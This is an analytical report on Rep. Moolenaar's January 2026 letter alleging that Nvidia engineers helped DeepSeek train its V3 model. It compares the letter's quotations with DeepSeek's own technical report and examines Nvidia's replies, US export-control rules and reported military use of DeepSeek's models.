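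In the best public example of joint tuning by Nvidia's engineers, they worked on DeepSeek's code with the developers of SGLang rather than with DeepSeek. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (June 2025), SGLang's developers describe how they made DeepSeek's models generate text 2.7 times as fast on Nvidia's GB200 system. They thank several Nvidia teams, including four DevTech engineers by name. The teams' contributions included versions of DeepGEMM and DeepEP for Blackwell chips, faster attention kernels and help with operating the machines. Moolenaar's phrase "technology development personnel" might refer to this kind of help, but this work came half a year after V3 and concerned inference on chips that DeepSeek had not used for that model.

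Nvidia also contributed code directly to DeepSeek. In a news entry dated 1 August 2025 for its FlashMLA library, DeepSeek thanks Nvidia for attention kernels for Blackwell chips. The kernels cover both the forward pass and the backward pass, which only training needs, so Nvidia's engineers were openly supplying DeepSeek with training code by then. The kernels do not run on the H800, and they arrived more than seven months after DeepSeek finished V3.

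## The committee's inquiry and the letter of January 2026

The committee's inquiry into Nvidia and DeepSeek began with a suspicion of chip smuggling. In April 2025 the committee published a report on DeepSeek that contains nothing about help from Nvidia's engineers. On the same day it asked Nvidia for documents, including the company's communications with DeepSeek. The records Moolenaar quoted in his January 2026 letter appear to come from Nvidia's response.

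### The April 2025 report

In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published on 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China and censoring its chatbot's answers. The committee also said DeepSeek had very probably copied American models by training on their outputs. Its fourth finding was that DeepSeek appeared to use tens of thousands of export-restricted Nvidia chips.

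The committee took its numbers from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated that DeepSeek had access to 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. The H20 is another chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US rules. Nvidia could at one time have sold most of these chips to China without a licence, so the estimate is not in itself evidence of smuggling, though the H100s are harder to explain as legal sales.

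The committee suspected that Chinese buyers were getting chips through third countries. Singapore accounted for a significant part of Nvidia's reported revenue, but chips shipped there brought in less than 2 percent of the total. Claims Journal (2025), an insurance trade publication, reported Nvidia's answer that the products associated with Singapore went to other places, "including the United States and Taiwan, not to China".

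The House Select Committee on China also criticised Nvidia for designing chips that stayed just within the export limits. Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), lists this under "Corporate Complicity". The committee's Democrats left that item out of their own version, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025).

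None of these accusations concerns engineering help. The committee came closest to the subject when it recommended considering a requirement that chip makers track who uses their products, including through "servicing support contracts".

### The request to Nvidia

Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, sent their request to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on the day the report came out. ML Strategies' *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025), a summary by a Washington consultancy, lists three demands:

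- **Customers:** a list of buyers of certain AI chips in China and other Asian countries
- **Communications:** Nvidia's exchanges with DeepSeek
- **Contracts:** any agreements with Chinese entities that the US government had banned or restricted

The first demand covered customers from 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, according to Claims Journal. Shanthi M (2025), in *Nvidia Faces House Panel Probe Over Alleged Supply To China's DeepSeek*, adds that it concerned Hopper chips, such as the H800, and Blackwell chips. The lawmakers gave Nvidia two weeks, until 30 April, to respond.

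The committee mainly wanted to find out how restricted chips might have reached DeepSeek. It thought DeepSeek's ability to build advanced models suggested that "loopholes or indirect channels may still exist" in the export controls. Only its demand for communications related to technical help, although the committee's press release mentions only questions about sales.

By January 2026 Moolenaar was offering another explanation for DeepSeek's success, which was that Nvidia's engineers had helped it get more out of the H800. Both explanations could be true, since DeepSeek could have received help with some chips and smuggled others, but they compete as explanations of V3. Moolenaar cited the 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours as evidence, which assumes that DeepSeek truthfully reported the chips it trained on. If the company had secretly used H100s for V3, the figure would be false and would not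 be evidence of what anyone had achieved with H800s.

### What Nvidia handed over

In the letter, Moolenaar refers to "documents produced to the Committee", "NVIDIA records", "internal reporting" and Nvidia's "own materials". He does not say how many documents there are, who wrote them or when Nvidia delivered them. None of the letter's eight footnotes cites an Nvidia document. In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, by contrast, the committee noted when it had an unpublished source on file, such as a statement from OpenAI. A reader of the letter cannot tell whether the quotations come from one Nvidia document or several, or whether they appeared next to each other in the original.

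The Reuters story *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that the documents cover Nvidia's activities from 2024. Moolenaar's letter gives no dates for the documents, so Reuters must have learned this some other way.

Nvidia's staff may have written some of the documents later than that. Moolenaar quotes a reference to the "open-source DeepSeek-R1 model", which DeepSeek did not release until January 2025. However, that quotation comes from Nvidia's "own materials", which may be public rather than records the committee obtained.

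Moolenaar wrote the January 2026 letter alone, in the first person, and Krishnamoorthi did not sign it. The letter therefore presents the chairman's reading of the documents rather than a bipartisan finding like those of April 2025.

### What Moolenaar quotes and what he adds

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the letter but not the documents it is based on. Moolenaar presents two findings, one on training DeepSeek's models and one on distributing them. Each combines short quotations with his interpretation of them.

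| Statement in the letter | Type | Public match for the wording |
|---|---|---|
| "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" | Quotation, from Nvidia records | V3 report, introduction |
| "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training" | Quotation, from "internal reporting" | V3 report, abstract |
| Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek make training much more efficient | Paraphrase of Nvidia records | None known |
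| US developers typically need more GPU-hours | Moolenaar's comparison | – |
| "deprecated" H800 chips | One quoted word, no source given | None known |
| Nvidia's support allowed near-frontier performance on these chips | Inference | – |
| "offering DeepSeek as an NVIDIA NIM" | Quotation, no document named | None known |
| "automatically generating GPU attention kernels without explicit programming" | Quotation, from Nvidia's "own materials" | Almost the same words in Nvidia's February 2025 article |
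| Nvidia's support let DeepSeek "dramatically improve R1" | Moolenaar's summary of the records | – |

Moolenaar attributes the central claim, in the third row, to Nvidia's records but states it in his own words. The two quotations in the same sentence describe how DeepSeek trained V3 efficiently and how many GPU-hours it needed, and neither mentions Nvidia's staff.

His wording also grows stronger as he moves away from the records. In the sentence he attributes to the records, Nvidia's staff "helped" DeepSeek. In the next sentence, which begins "In effect", Nvidia's support "allowed" DeepSeek to get near-frontier performance from H800s. The heading above both sentences states that Nvidia "enabled" DeepSeek to achieve "frontier" performance. Unlike "helped", "enabled" implies that DeepSeek needed the help, and the letter contains no quotation on that point.

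Moolenaar's description of the internal reporting as "boasting" is also an interpretation. An Nvidia employee might have quoted the GPU-hours to claim credit for Nvidia's engineers, out of pleasure that a customer had used Nvidia's H800 so well, or simply to pass on news. The V3 report presents the GPU-hours as DeepSeek's own achievement.

### "Deprecated" chips

Programmers call a product or feature deprecated when it still works but its maker advises against using it, often because a replacement exists. Nvidia could have used the word for the H800 after October 2023, when it could no longer sell the chip to China without a licence. If it did, "deprecated" would come from the records and would suggest that Nvidia's staff knew they were discussing a discontinued product.

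But Moolenaar does not attribute the word to anyone, so the quotation marks do not establish that Nvidia used it. He may have used them to show that he was using the word loosely, or he may have meant "degraded", which would suit his argument about a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet export rules.

The word also makes the H800 sound worse than it was, since the chip still did AI arithmetic as fast as an H100. Getting V3's performance from H800s was an achievement, but the hardware was not obsolete.

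### V3 or R1

Moolenaar introduces both findings as showing how Nvidia helped DeepSeek "dramatically improve R1", but his evidence on training concerns V3. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so it benefited again from anything that had made V3 cheaper or better. Help with V3 in 2024 could therefore have contributed indirectly to R1, even if no Nvidia engineer worked on R1's own training.

"Improve" could also describe a different kind of help. In 2025, Nvidia's engineers worked publicly on making R1 run faster on the company's chips. If some of the records concern that work, Moolenaar could be right that Nvidia improved R1 in the sense of speeding it up for users, but the work would not have affected the GPU-hours he cites.

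Bloomberg conflates V3 and R1. It reports that Moolenaar wrote that DeepSeek achieved R1's performance thanks to what Nvidia called "an optimized co-design". The letter links that phrase to V3's training efficiency, and its finding on training does not mention R1. Bloomberg also puts "an" inside the quotation marks, but the letter has it outside, so the word is Moolenaar's and not part of the record he quotes.

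### The NIM proposal and the kernels

Moolenaar's second finding is that Nvidia "moved to operationalize and distribute DeepSeek" to businesses. His first piece of evidence is the proposal to offer DeepSeek as a NIM. He does not state whether Nvidia's staff made the proposal to DeepSeek or only to each other. Only a proposal to DeepSeek would be evidence of business contact between the companies, since R1's parameters were public and Nvidia could have offered the model without contacting DeepSeek.

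The other evidence is Nvidia's use of R1 to write attention kernels. Moolenaar infers that this embedded Chinese models further in Nvidia's "development pipeline". Nvidia's public article describes an experiment whose results were not yet consistent enough for wider use, which is much less than a change to how the company develops software. The quotation contains no further detail on this, though the records may.

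This finding is better documented than the one on training, because Nvidia carried out both activities in public, but it does little to show whether Nvidia helped train V3.

### A customer that looked civilian

Moolenaar concedes that DeepSeek looked like "a civilian AI research lab" when Nvidia worked with it, and that nothing in the public record marked it as a military contractor. He writes that Nvidia treated DeepSeek as "a legitimate commercial partner deserving of standard technical support." That phrase is Moolenaar's, though readers could easily mistake it for Nvidia's when news stories quote it.

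The concession helps Moolenaar's argument. He wants Commerce to enforce its rule on Nvidia's H200 chips strictly, and he argues that sellers cannot reliably tell civilian customers in China from military ones. Nvidia is a more persuasive example of this if it acted in good faith and still misjudged its customer. He therefore needs to show only that Nvidia dealt with DeepSeek as an ordinary customer, not that its support was secret, improper or unusually close.

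This may also explain why the letter has so little technical detail. Moolenaar was making a case about future chip sales and did not need to establish which engineers fixed which kernels in 2024. The House Select Committee on China's press release about the letter, *Moolenaar* (2026), focuses on the Chinese military and repeats neither the GPU-hours nor the phrase about co-design.

One quotation in the letter concerns the relationship itself. Moolenaar reports that Nvidia's stated purpose was "to promote the [AI] ecosystem flywheel and improve NVIDIA's products". In business jargon, a flywheel is a cycle that reinforces itself. When more developers write software for Nvidia's chips, the chips become more useful, which attracts more buyers and then more developers. This is the usual commercial reason for developer support. Since Moolenaar writes that Nvidia "asserts" this, the words may come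 from the company's answer to the committee rather than from an older internal document. They are better evidence of a working relationship than either quotation about V3, but they don't show what the two companies worked on.

### The same words in DeepSeek's report

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* contains both quotations about training. The letter and the report are both public, so anyone can compare them.

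| | Letter, January 2026 | V3 report, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training" | The same eleven words, in the abstract |
| Co-design | an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" | "our optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", in the introduction |
| Credit for the result | DeepSeek, with help from Nvidia | DeepSeek |

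The wording matches more closely than the shared subject requires, since DeepSeek makes the same two points elsewhere in the introduction in slightly different words. There, V3 "costs only 2.788M GPU hours", without the name of the chip, and a list of the report's contributions refers to "the co-design" without "optimized". Moolenaar's quotation about GPU hours matches the abstract, and his quotation about co-design matches the sentence about training costs. The abstract does not mention co-design, so whoever wrote the records had wording from two parts of the report, either directly or through a summary that combined them.

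Two people writing independently are unlikely to write the same eleven-word sentence with the same abbreviated figure. "Optimized co-design" is less distinctive, because co-design is a common term in computer engineering, but the full phrase containing it is long enough that a coincidence is unlikely. One text must have drawn on the other, or both on a third text.

Reuters quoted both phrases in its story on the letter without mentioning the V3 report, and Bloomberg attributed the phrase about co-design to Nvidia. Moolenaar, Nvidia and DeepSeek are not known to have commented publicly on the match.

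### Three possible origins

Nvidia's staff could have taken the words from the V3 report to summarise it. They could have used DeepSeek's words to describe a result they had helped to achieve. Or the two companies could have worked on a common text from which both documents drew. These possibilities have different consequences for what the quotations prove:

| Origin of the wording | Earliest likely date of the record | What the quotations show about training help |
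|---|---|---|
| Summary of the V3 report | Late December 2024 | Nothing |
| Nvidia's own help, described in DeepSeek's words | Late December 2024, or earlier if Nvidia had a draft | Little without the surrounding text |
| A text from joint work | Shortly before the report's publication | The companies cooperated closely, at least on describing the result |

The simplest explanation is that Nvidia employees were summarizing the V3 paper. V3 mattered to Nvidia because a customer had trained a leading model on fairly few of its chips. Employees would naturally have reported this to their managers, and the quickest way to do so was to copy the main figure from the abstract. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, which required no inside information, combined the same phrase and figure in 2025. Moolenaar's description of the source as "internal reporting" also fits a summary.

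An Nvidia engineer could almost as easily have written a progress report on the company's work with DeepSeek and borrowed DeepSeek's description of the outcome. Company staff often do this when they report on projects with customers. The quoted words would then be DeepSeek's, but the sentences around them would describe real help from Nvidia. Moolenaar's paraphrase would be accurate even though his quotations did not support it. Readers of the letter cannot distinguish this case from a plain summary, because the quotations would be the same in both.

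A common text is less likely. In the V3 report, DeepSeek writes of "our" co-design and lists only its own staff as contributors. It had also used the term earlier, in the title of an August 2024 paper on its Fire-Flyer computing system ("Software-Hardware Co-Design"), which *DeepSeek Unmasked* cites in an endnote. In May 2025, DeepSeek's researchers presented V3 as an example of "hardware-aware model co-design", in a passage quoted by the South China Morning Post. The vocabulary therefore looks like DeepSeek's own, although companies that cooperate on a publication do not always acknowledge it.

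The missing word "our" does little to show which explanation is right. Moolenaar may have started the quotation after it to fit his sentence, or the record may have had "their" or no such word. If the record does contain "our", an aide to the committee could have taken it to mean Nvidia's when the writer was only copying from DeepSeek. Seeing the full sentence would resolve this.

### What the date of the record would settle

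DeepSeek published the V3 report in late December 2024. If the record is older than that, an Nvidia employee could not have copied it from the published version, so Nvidia must have seen a draft or the two companies must have shared a text. Either would be much better evidence of close contact than anything the letter quotes.

Even a shared text is unlikely to have been much older than the report. The total of 2.788 million GPU-hours includes V3's post-training, so DeepSeek knew the final figure only when that ended. It could have forecast the hours from the planned number of tokens and the cluster's speed, but the V3 report's reference list shows that DeepSeek was still consulting sources on 19 November 2024. It is therefore implausible that the text was finished in the summer or early autumn.

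It therefore matters when Nvidia's staff wrote the documents. If they wrote all of them in 2024, as Reuters could be taken to mean, they had only a few days to copy from the published report. That is possible, but the short time makes a draft or a shared text a more likely source than it would otherwise be. If the record dates from 2025, they had ample time to copy from the public report. Reuters describes the activities the documents cover but does not say when anyone wrote them, so a 2025 date remains possible.

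A record written after publication could still describe earlier help. Its date would show where the wording could have come from, but not when Nvidia's engineers did the work. To establish when they did it, the committee would need messages from before or during V3's training, which must have begun by early November 2024.

### What the unquoted records might show

The records may include such messages, since Reuters reports that they cover Nvidia's activities from 2024. For much of that year, Nvidia's engineers could still have advised on V3's design or worked on its kernels. Moolenaar writes that the records, which are not public, show Nvidia's staff helping DeepSeek train more efficiently. He may be summarising emails or support reports without quoting them. Technical exchanges are hard to use in a four-page political letter, and the committee may also have wanted to protect commercial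 information.

Another reason to take the paraphrase seriously is that Nvidia has the same documents and could expose an invented account of them. A committee chairman would therefore take a considerable risk by saying the company's records showed it had helped if they did not.

A misreading is more plausible than an invention. An internal report might list meetings with DeepSeek on one page and summarise V3's training on another. A reader without a technical background could take the training results to be the product of the meetings, especially if the report didn't clearly distinguish training a model from running it. "Technical support" covers both, and the support described in the records could be mostly or entirely about running DeepSeek's models.

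The letter also gives no concrete example of Nvidia's help, which counts against extensive help with training. One problem that Nvidia solved, or one measurement from before and after its engineers became involved, would have been more persuasive than a phrase about co-design. Moolenaar instead chose two phrases that also appear in a public report, which suggests that the committee either had nothing more specific or did not recognise the value of what it had. A single dated exchange between engineers from before November 2024 would be stronger evidence about V3's training than both quotations.

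## The replies, and whether the help broke or weakened the export rules

Nvidia answered Moolenaar's letter with two statements, but neither addresses his central allegation that its engineers helped DeepSeek train V3. Ordinary help of that kind was probably legal in 2024. It is harder to say whether the help weakened the export rules.

### What Nvidia, China and others replied

In the first statement, which The Standard carried in its Reuters report, Nvidia said that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. In the second, which appears in 3DTested's *Nvidia says Chinese military dependence on American tech would be 'nonsensical'*, Nvidia said that critics of the Trump administration "are unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors" and that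 America should want its companies to compete for "vetted and approved" commercial customers.

Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told Reuters that China opposes moves to "overstretch the concept of national security" and asked the United States to keep supply chains stable. The Commerce Department did not immediately reply to Reuters, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside Chinese business hours. Neither is known to have replied publicly since. Moolenaar had asked the department for a briefing by 13 February 2026, which it could have given in private.

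Nvidia's statements concern the Chinese military and chip sales and, as 3DTested points out, do not directly address the technical assistance. Nvidia did not say whether its engineers worked on V3's training or, if they did, when they did so and what they changed. It also did not say whether it had proposed the NIM package to DeepSeek or whether the words about co-design were its own.

Nvidia's silence is weak evidence either way. If the records contained nothing about training help, the company could easily have said so. But companies under congressional investigation often avoid discussing documents they have handed over, and Nvidia may have preferred to argue about chip sales, which matter more to its business.

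Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified under oath to two House committees on 1 December 2026. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that he said "I do not recall" 138 times, by the committees' count, in a transcript of more than 250 pages. The six excerpts highlighted in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) do not mention the help for DeepSeek. Neither does the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), which records Huang's testimony that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for complying with export controls.

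### When advice needed a licence in 2024

Moolenaar does not allege that Nvidia's help broke the law, but American export rules can restrict advice as well as goods. In 2024, the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, restricted advice in several ways.

The export rules control technology, meaning the information needed to develop or produce a controlled product. Sharing it with a recipient in China counts as an export, whether through a document, a conversation or a demonstration. The H800 had been controlled since October 2023, so Nvidia would have needed a licence to give DeepSeek the chip's confidential circuit designs.

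Explaining to a customer how to move data between H800s without disturbing other calculations does not reveal how to design or make the chip. The rules also cover technology for the "use" of servers containing controlled chips, but the department's definition of "use" requires all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Advice on operation alone does not meet that definition. The rules did not cover information that Nvidia had already published, such as the CUTLASS code.

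Other restrictions depended on the customer. Exporters generally need a licence to send controlled goods or technology to a company on the Entity List, the department's main trade blacklist, but DeepSeek was not on it. Exporters also needed a licence for certain items if they knew that a Chinese buyer would use them for military purposes. Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a company cannot escape the rule by choosing not to find out. But Moolenaar himself writes that nothing in the public record identified DeepSeek as a military contractor.

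The regulations also limit what "US persons" may do, even if they export nothing. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and companies organised under US law. In 2024 they needed a licence to support work on weapons of mass destruction, Chinese military intelligence or China's most advanced chip factories. The limits did not cover training a language model for a civilian company. In July 2024 the department proposed extending them to support for foreign militaries more generally, but had not adopted the proposal by the end of that year.

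A Chinese citizen working in China for a Chinese subsidiary of Nvidia would generally not count as a US person. So it could matter which engineers gave the help and where they worked, but Moolenaar specifies neither.

### The supercomputer rule

The restriction on supercomputers comes closest to DeepSeek's case. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send many kinds of chips and computers to China if they know the products will go into a supercomputer, even if the chips fall below the ordinary thresholds. A system counts as a supercomputer if it reaches 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision or 200 at 32-bit within 41,600 cubic feet. That space holds about 400 server racks, so DeepSeek's 256 nodes would fit easily.

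Nvidia had cut the H800's 64-bit speed, so the 32-bit figure is the one to check. It depends on which of the chip's circuits count:

| Circuits | Speed per chip, trillion operations per second | 2,048 chips | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic units | 67 | 137 petaflops | 200 petaflops |
| Tensor cores, in Nvidia's TF32 format | about 495 | about 1,010 petaflops | 200 petaflops |

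TF32 takes in 32-bit numbers but keeps only 19 bits of each when multiplying, so it is debatable whether it counts as 32-bit arithmetic. If it does, DeepSeek's cluster was five times over the limit. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had already referred to the definition in a July 2025 letter about H20 sales.

Even then, the supercomputer rule covers supplying the hardware, not advising on how to program it. Advice could violate a separate provision, General Prohibition Ten, which forbids servicing a product while knowing that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. If Nvidia's engineers had known that DeepSeek's chips were smuggled, or that an exporter had knowingly supplied them for an illegal supercomputer, their work on those machines might have been unlawful. It is unclear, though, whether improving a customer's code counts as servicing its chips. There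 is no public evidence that the engineers knew anything of the kind about DeepSeek's chips.

On the facts in Moolenaar's letter, ordinary programming support for lawfully sold H800s did not need a licence. That conclusion could change if the unpublished Nvidia records showed that engineers shared confidential chip designs or knew of an illegal sale.

### The May 2025 guidance on AI training

In a policy statement on 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that US persons may need a licence to support AI model training for a company headquartered in China if they know the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The department was interpreting existing rules, so it did not introduce a general ban on helping Chinese developers.

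Whether help given after that date was legal would still depend on what Nvidia knew, but ignorance would be harder to claim. The department had by then named AI training as a risk, and Reuters reported later in 2025 that US officials believed DeepSeek was aiding China's military. Such a report would give a careful company reason to ask more questions, but it would not settle whether the help was legal, because the regulations define military intelligence more narrowly than the military as a whole.

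The attention kernels that DeepSeek thanked Nvidia for in August 2025 came after the guidance and included code for training, so they are a useful test of whether the help broke the rules. Because the code was public, Nvidia did not need a licence to export it as technology. The limits on US persons cover support for an activity, so publishing the code does not automatically remove the risk of breaking them. But a violation would require knowledge of a prohibited use, and DeepSeek's acknowledgement contains no sign that Nvidia had such knowledge.

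### Moolenaar's argument that Nvidia weakened the rules

Help can be legal and still defeat the purpose of a rule. In his letter for the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar writes that Nvidia's support let DeepSeek get near-frontier performance from H800s, "undermining the export-control bottlenecks that U.S. policy was designed to impose". Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

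1. The export rules left DeepSeek with chips that had slow links.
2. The co-design of V3 made slow links matter less.
3. Nvidia's engineers helped with that co-design.
4. Nvidia therefore undermined the export rules.

The H800's NVLink was slow, but V3's main obstacle was InfiniBand, which the rule did not restrict. The Commerce Department had also dropped its link-speed test in October 2023, before the period covered by the Nvidia records. By 2024 American policy relied on keeping new chips out of China, and the slow links were left over from a rule that the government considered inadequate.

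The claim about co-design has better support. DeepSeek's measures hid much of the communication time, and its H800s processed text about as fast as H100s did in Nvidia's later tests. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the SemiAnalysis founder argues that AI's largest efficiency gains come from co-design, because optimising the model, the kernels and the chip together can turn several twofold gains into a hundredfold one. DeepSeek could optimise only the model and the kernels, because Nvidia had already designed the chip. Patel also explains that DeepSeek chose V3's type of experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes both the H100 and the H800. Much of the co-design would therefore have been worthwhile even without export rules.

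### Whether Nvidia's help made the difference

The argument depends mostly on how much Nvidia contributed to the co-design. If its engineers contributed little, DeepSeek got around the slow links largely by itself when it built V3, and Nvidia can hardly be blamed for that. The only public evidence that they contributed is Moolenaar's paraphrase of the records, because both quotations that accompany it match DeepSeek's own report.

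Speaking generally about Nvidia's work with AI labs, Huang said in an April 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company's engineers often double the speed of a lab's software. He gave a range from 50 percent faster to three times as fast. He called the number of engineers assigned to the labs "insane" and compared Nvidia's GPUs to Formula 1 cars, which many people could drive at a hundred miles an hour but only experts could push to the limit.

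Huang was explaining why customers should keep buying from Nvidia, so he had a reason to choose impressive examples. He did not say that DeepSeek was one of them. Some of his figures seem to apply to single kernels. If a kernel takes up a fifth of the training time, doubling its speed shortens the run by only a tenth. Still, the range gives a rough upper limit on what Nvidia's help could have changed. The table assumes that the help sped up V3's entire training run.

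| Speed-up from Nvidia's help | GPU-hours without the help | Time on 2,048 chips | Extra H800s with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 million | 57 days | 0 |
| 1.5 times | 4.2 million | 85 days | 1,024 |
| 2 times | 5.6 million | 113 days | 2,048 |
| 3 times | 8.4 million | 170 days | 4,096 |

In the most extreme case, DeepSeek would have needed less than six months to train V3 without Nvidia's help. That would have been a serious delay in a fast-moving field, and slower software would also have held back the company's experiments. But DeepSeek could still have trained V3 on the chips it had.

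The last column gives the best reason to take Moolenaar's argument seriously. In 2024 Nvidia could not have sold DeepSeek another 2,048 H800s without a licence, which the government would probably have refused. Doubling the speed of the existing cluster through engineering help would have had the same effect without a sale. If advice can replace chips, a policy that limits China's computing power has a gap. Capacity's *DeepSeek in spotlight* (2026), a trade press report on the letter, similarly describes a renewed debate over whether export controls can keep AI expertise from benefiting foreign militaries.

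Nvidia's help did not necessarily undermine the rules as they were written. The government already knew how to restrict expertise. In October 2022 it barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, but it did not do the same for help with AI training. Nvidia could reasonably have concluded that ordinary customer support was acceptable.

### Could DeepSeek have done it alone?

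DeepSeek's engineers could plausibly have done the work themselves, given their experience with an earlier training cluster and their own training framework.

Huang has argued both sides of this question. According to Geopolitechs, he said on Chinese state television in July 2025 that China's AI would keep advancing without Nvidia. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he credited Chinese researchers with "extremely smart algorithms", which they developed because they were short of computing power. But in the same interview he said that nobody knows Nvidia's chips better than Nvidia does and that labs would need its engineers "for quite some time". The statements are compatible if a capable team can reach a good result alone and a better one with help. Both also serve Nvidia's interests, since the first makes export controls look pointless and the second makes the company look indispensable.

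### The case for supporting Chinese developers

Nvidia's defenders can also argue that helping DeepSeek served American interests. Huang applies the flywheel argument to China, which he says has half of the world's AI developers. If they design their open models for Nvidia's chips, businesses in India or the Middle East that adopt those models have a reason to buy American hardware. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model first on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

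Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, doubted that this dependence would last. He pointed out that the American AI company Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and that selling Teslas and iPhones in China had not stopped Chinese competitors from overtaking them there. He also argued that more computing power lets Chinese companies train better models, including ones that can find security holes in American software. Huang replied that changing chips takes a lot of work and that losing the Chinese market would help Huawei grow.

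Other commentators were also unpersuaded. In *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*, Kantrowitz (2026) wrote that Huang's answers about selling to China "fell flat". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang was arguing for his company's interests.

DeepSeek's later plans fit either view. The Next Web's *Nvidia's Huang warns DeepSeek running on Huawei chips would be 'horrible'* reported in April 2026 that the company was preparing to launch its V4 model on a Huawei processor, which meant moving from Nvidia's software to Huawei's. If Nvidia's support was meant to keep DeepSeek on American technology, it did not do so for long, even though V3 had been designed for Hopper chips. Huang could answer that the export controls drove DeepSeek away by cutting off its supply of Nvidia's best chips.

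### The sale of the chips

DeepSeek could not have trained V3 this way without the H800s it already had, whatever Nvidia's engineers contributed in 2024. In a January 2025 letter to the national security adviser, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP called the H800 the first chip Nvidia had designed specifically to fall outside the controls, although the A800 came before it. In that passage, they blamed the gap in the rules rather than any advice from Nvidia, and concluded that the government needed to update its rules more often.

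Six months later, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) called a different Nvidia chip, the H20, "instrumental" in enabling R1. DeepSeek reported using H800s for R1's main training runs. The H20 could still have contributed in other ways, such as by running the finished model, but the committee's explanation also attributes DeepSeek's success to hardware.

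In January 2026 Moolenaar argued for the first time that technical support had been decisive, but he did not ask the Commerce Department to restrict it. His two recommendations concern who may use Nvidia's H200 chips in China and whether Americans should use Chinese AI models. Neither would have stopped an Nvidia engineer from helping a Chinese customer program chips the customer already owned.

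## Military use, the H200 rule and events up to December 2026

Moolenaar's letter was mainly about future chip sales. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell Chinese companies the H200, a chip with the H100's computing speed and more memory. The Commerce Department published its rule for these sales 13 days before the letter. Writing for the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Moolenaar asked the department to rigorously enforce the rule's restrictions on military users, "even if such enforcement effectively prevents H200 exports to the PRC altogether". He cited DeepSeek as an example of a customer that looked civilian but whose technology reached the Chinese military.

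He had already raised other objections. In December, Moolenaar (2025) told Lutnick he had serious concerns about giving China potentially millions of chips that were generations ahead of its own. On 14 January, Moolenaar (2026) asked whether American companies would still get enough of the memory that the H200 uses. By the end of January he had stopped contesting the president's decision. He praised the rule's safeguards and argued for applying them so strictly that few sales, if any, might qualify.

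### What China's military does with DeepSeek's models

Moolenaar's evidence of military use comes from two Washington think tanks. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies published a short analysis in March 2025. In October, the Jamestown Foundation published a study by Sunny Cheung and Kai-shing Lau that cites Chinese military procurement records. The table shows how Moolenaar describes each use.

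| Use | Source he cites | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Military hospitals and units that plan defence mobilisation | Foundation for Defense of Democracies | Reportedly begun |
| Command and control, and intelligence work | Jamestown Foundation | Tools "being adopted and tested for broader integration" |
| Police surveillance and data analysis | Jamestown Foundation | Reportedly being built into systems |

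The uses in the first row are the furthest from war. The title of the think tank's paper refers to "Non-Combat Duties", and a military hospital may well use a language model for the same tasks as a civilian hospital. Mobilisation planning is closer to war because it concerns how a country would call up people and supplies.

Use in command and intelligence work would matter most, but the evidence for it concerns adoption and testing. A procurement record can show that a military office wanted or bought a product containing DeepSeek's model. It is poor evidence of how well the product works or whether officers rely on it. Moolenaar also writes that the records "confirm" that DeepSeek is aligned with the Communist Party, but a buyer's records are weak evidence of the developer's politics.

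All of this evidence concerns DeepSeek's models, not Nvidia's chips. The House Select Committee on China blurred this distinction in its press release, where it said Nvidia products were used by DeepSeek "and then procured by the People's Liberation Army". The letter contains no example of the Chinese military buying or using an Nvidia chip.

### Whether a downloaded model implies a tie

DeepSeek publishes the parameters of its main models, so a military hospital can download R1 and run it without a contract or DeepSeek's knowledge. For example, Moolenaar's letter describes how the American security firm CrowdStrike downloaded R1 and tested it on its own computer, which did not make CrowdStrike a partner of DeepSeek.

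It would show a tie to China's military if, for example, DeepSeek had signed a contract with a military office, sent engineers to adapt a model, supplied an unpublished version or let the military use its computers. Reuters reported in 2025 that US officials believed DeepSeek was aiding China's military, which goes further than the military downloading its models, but Moolenaar did not cite that report.

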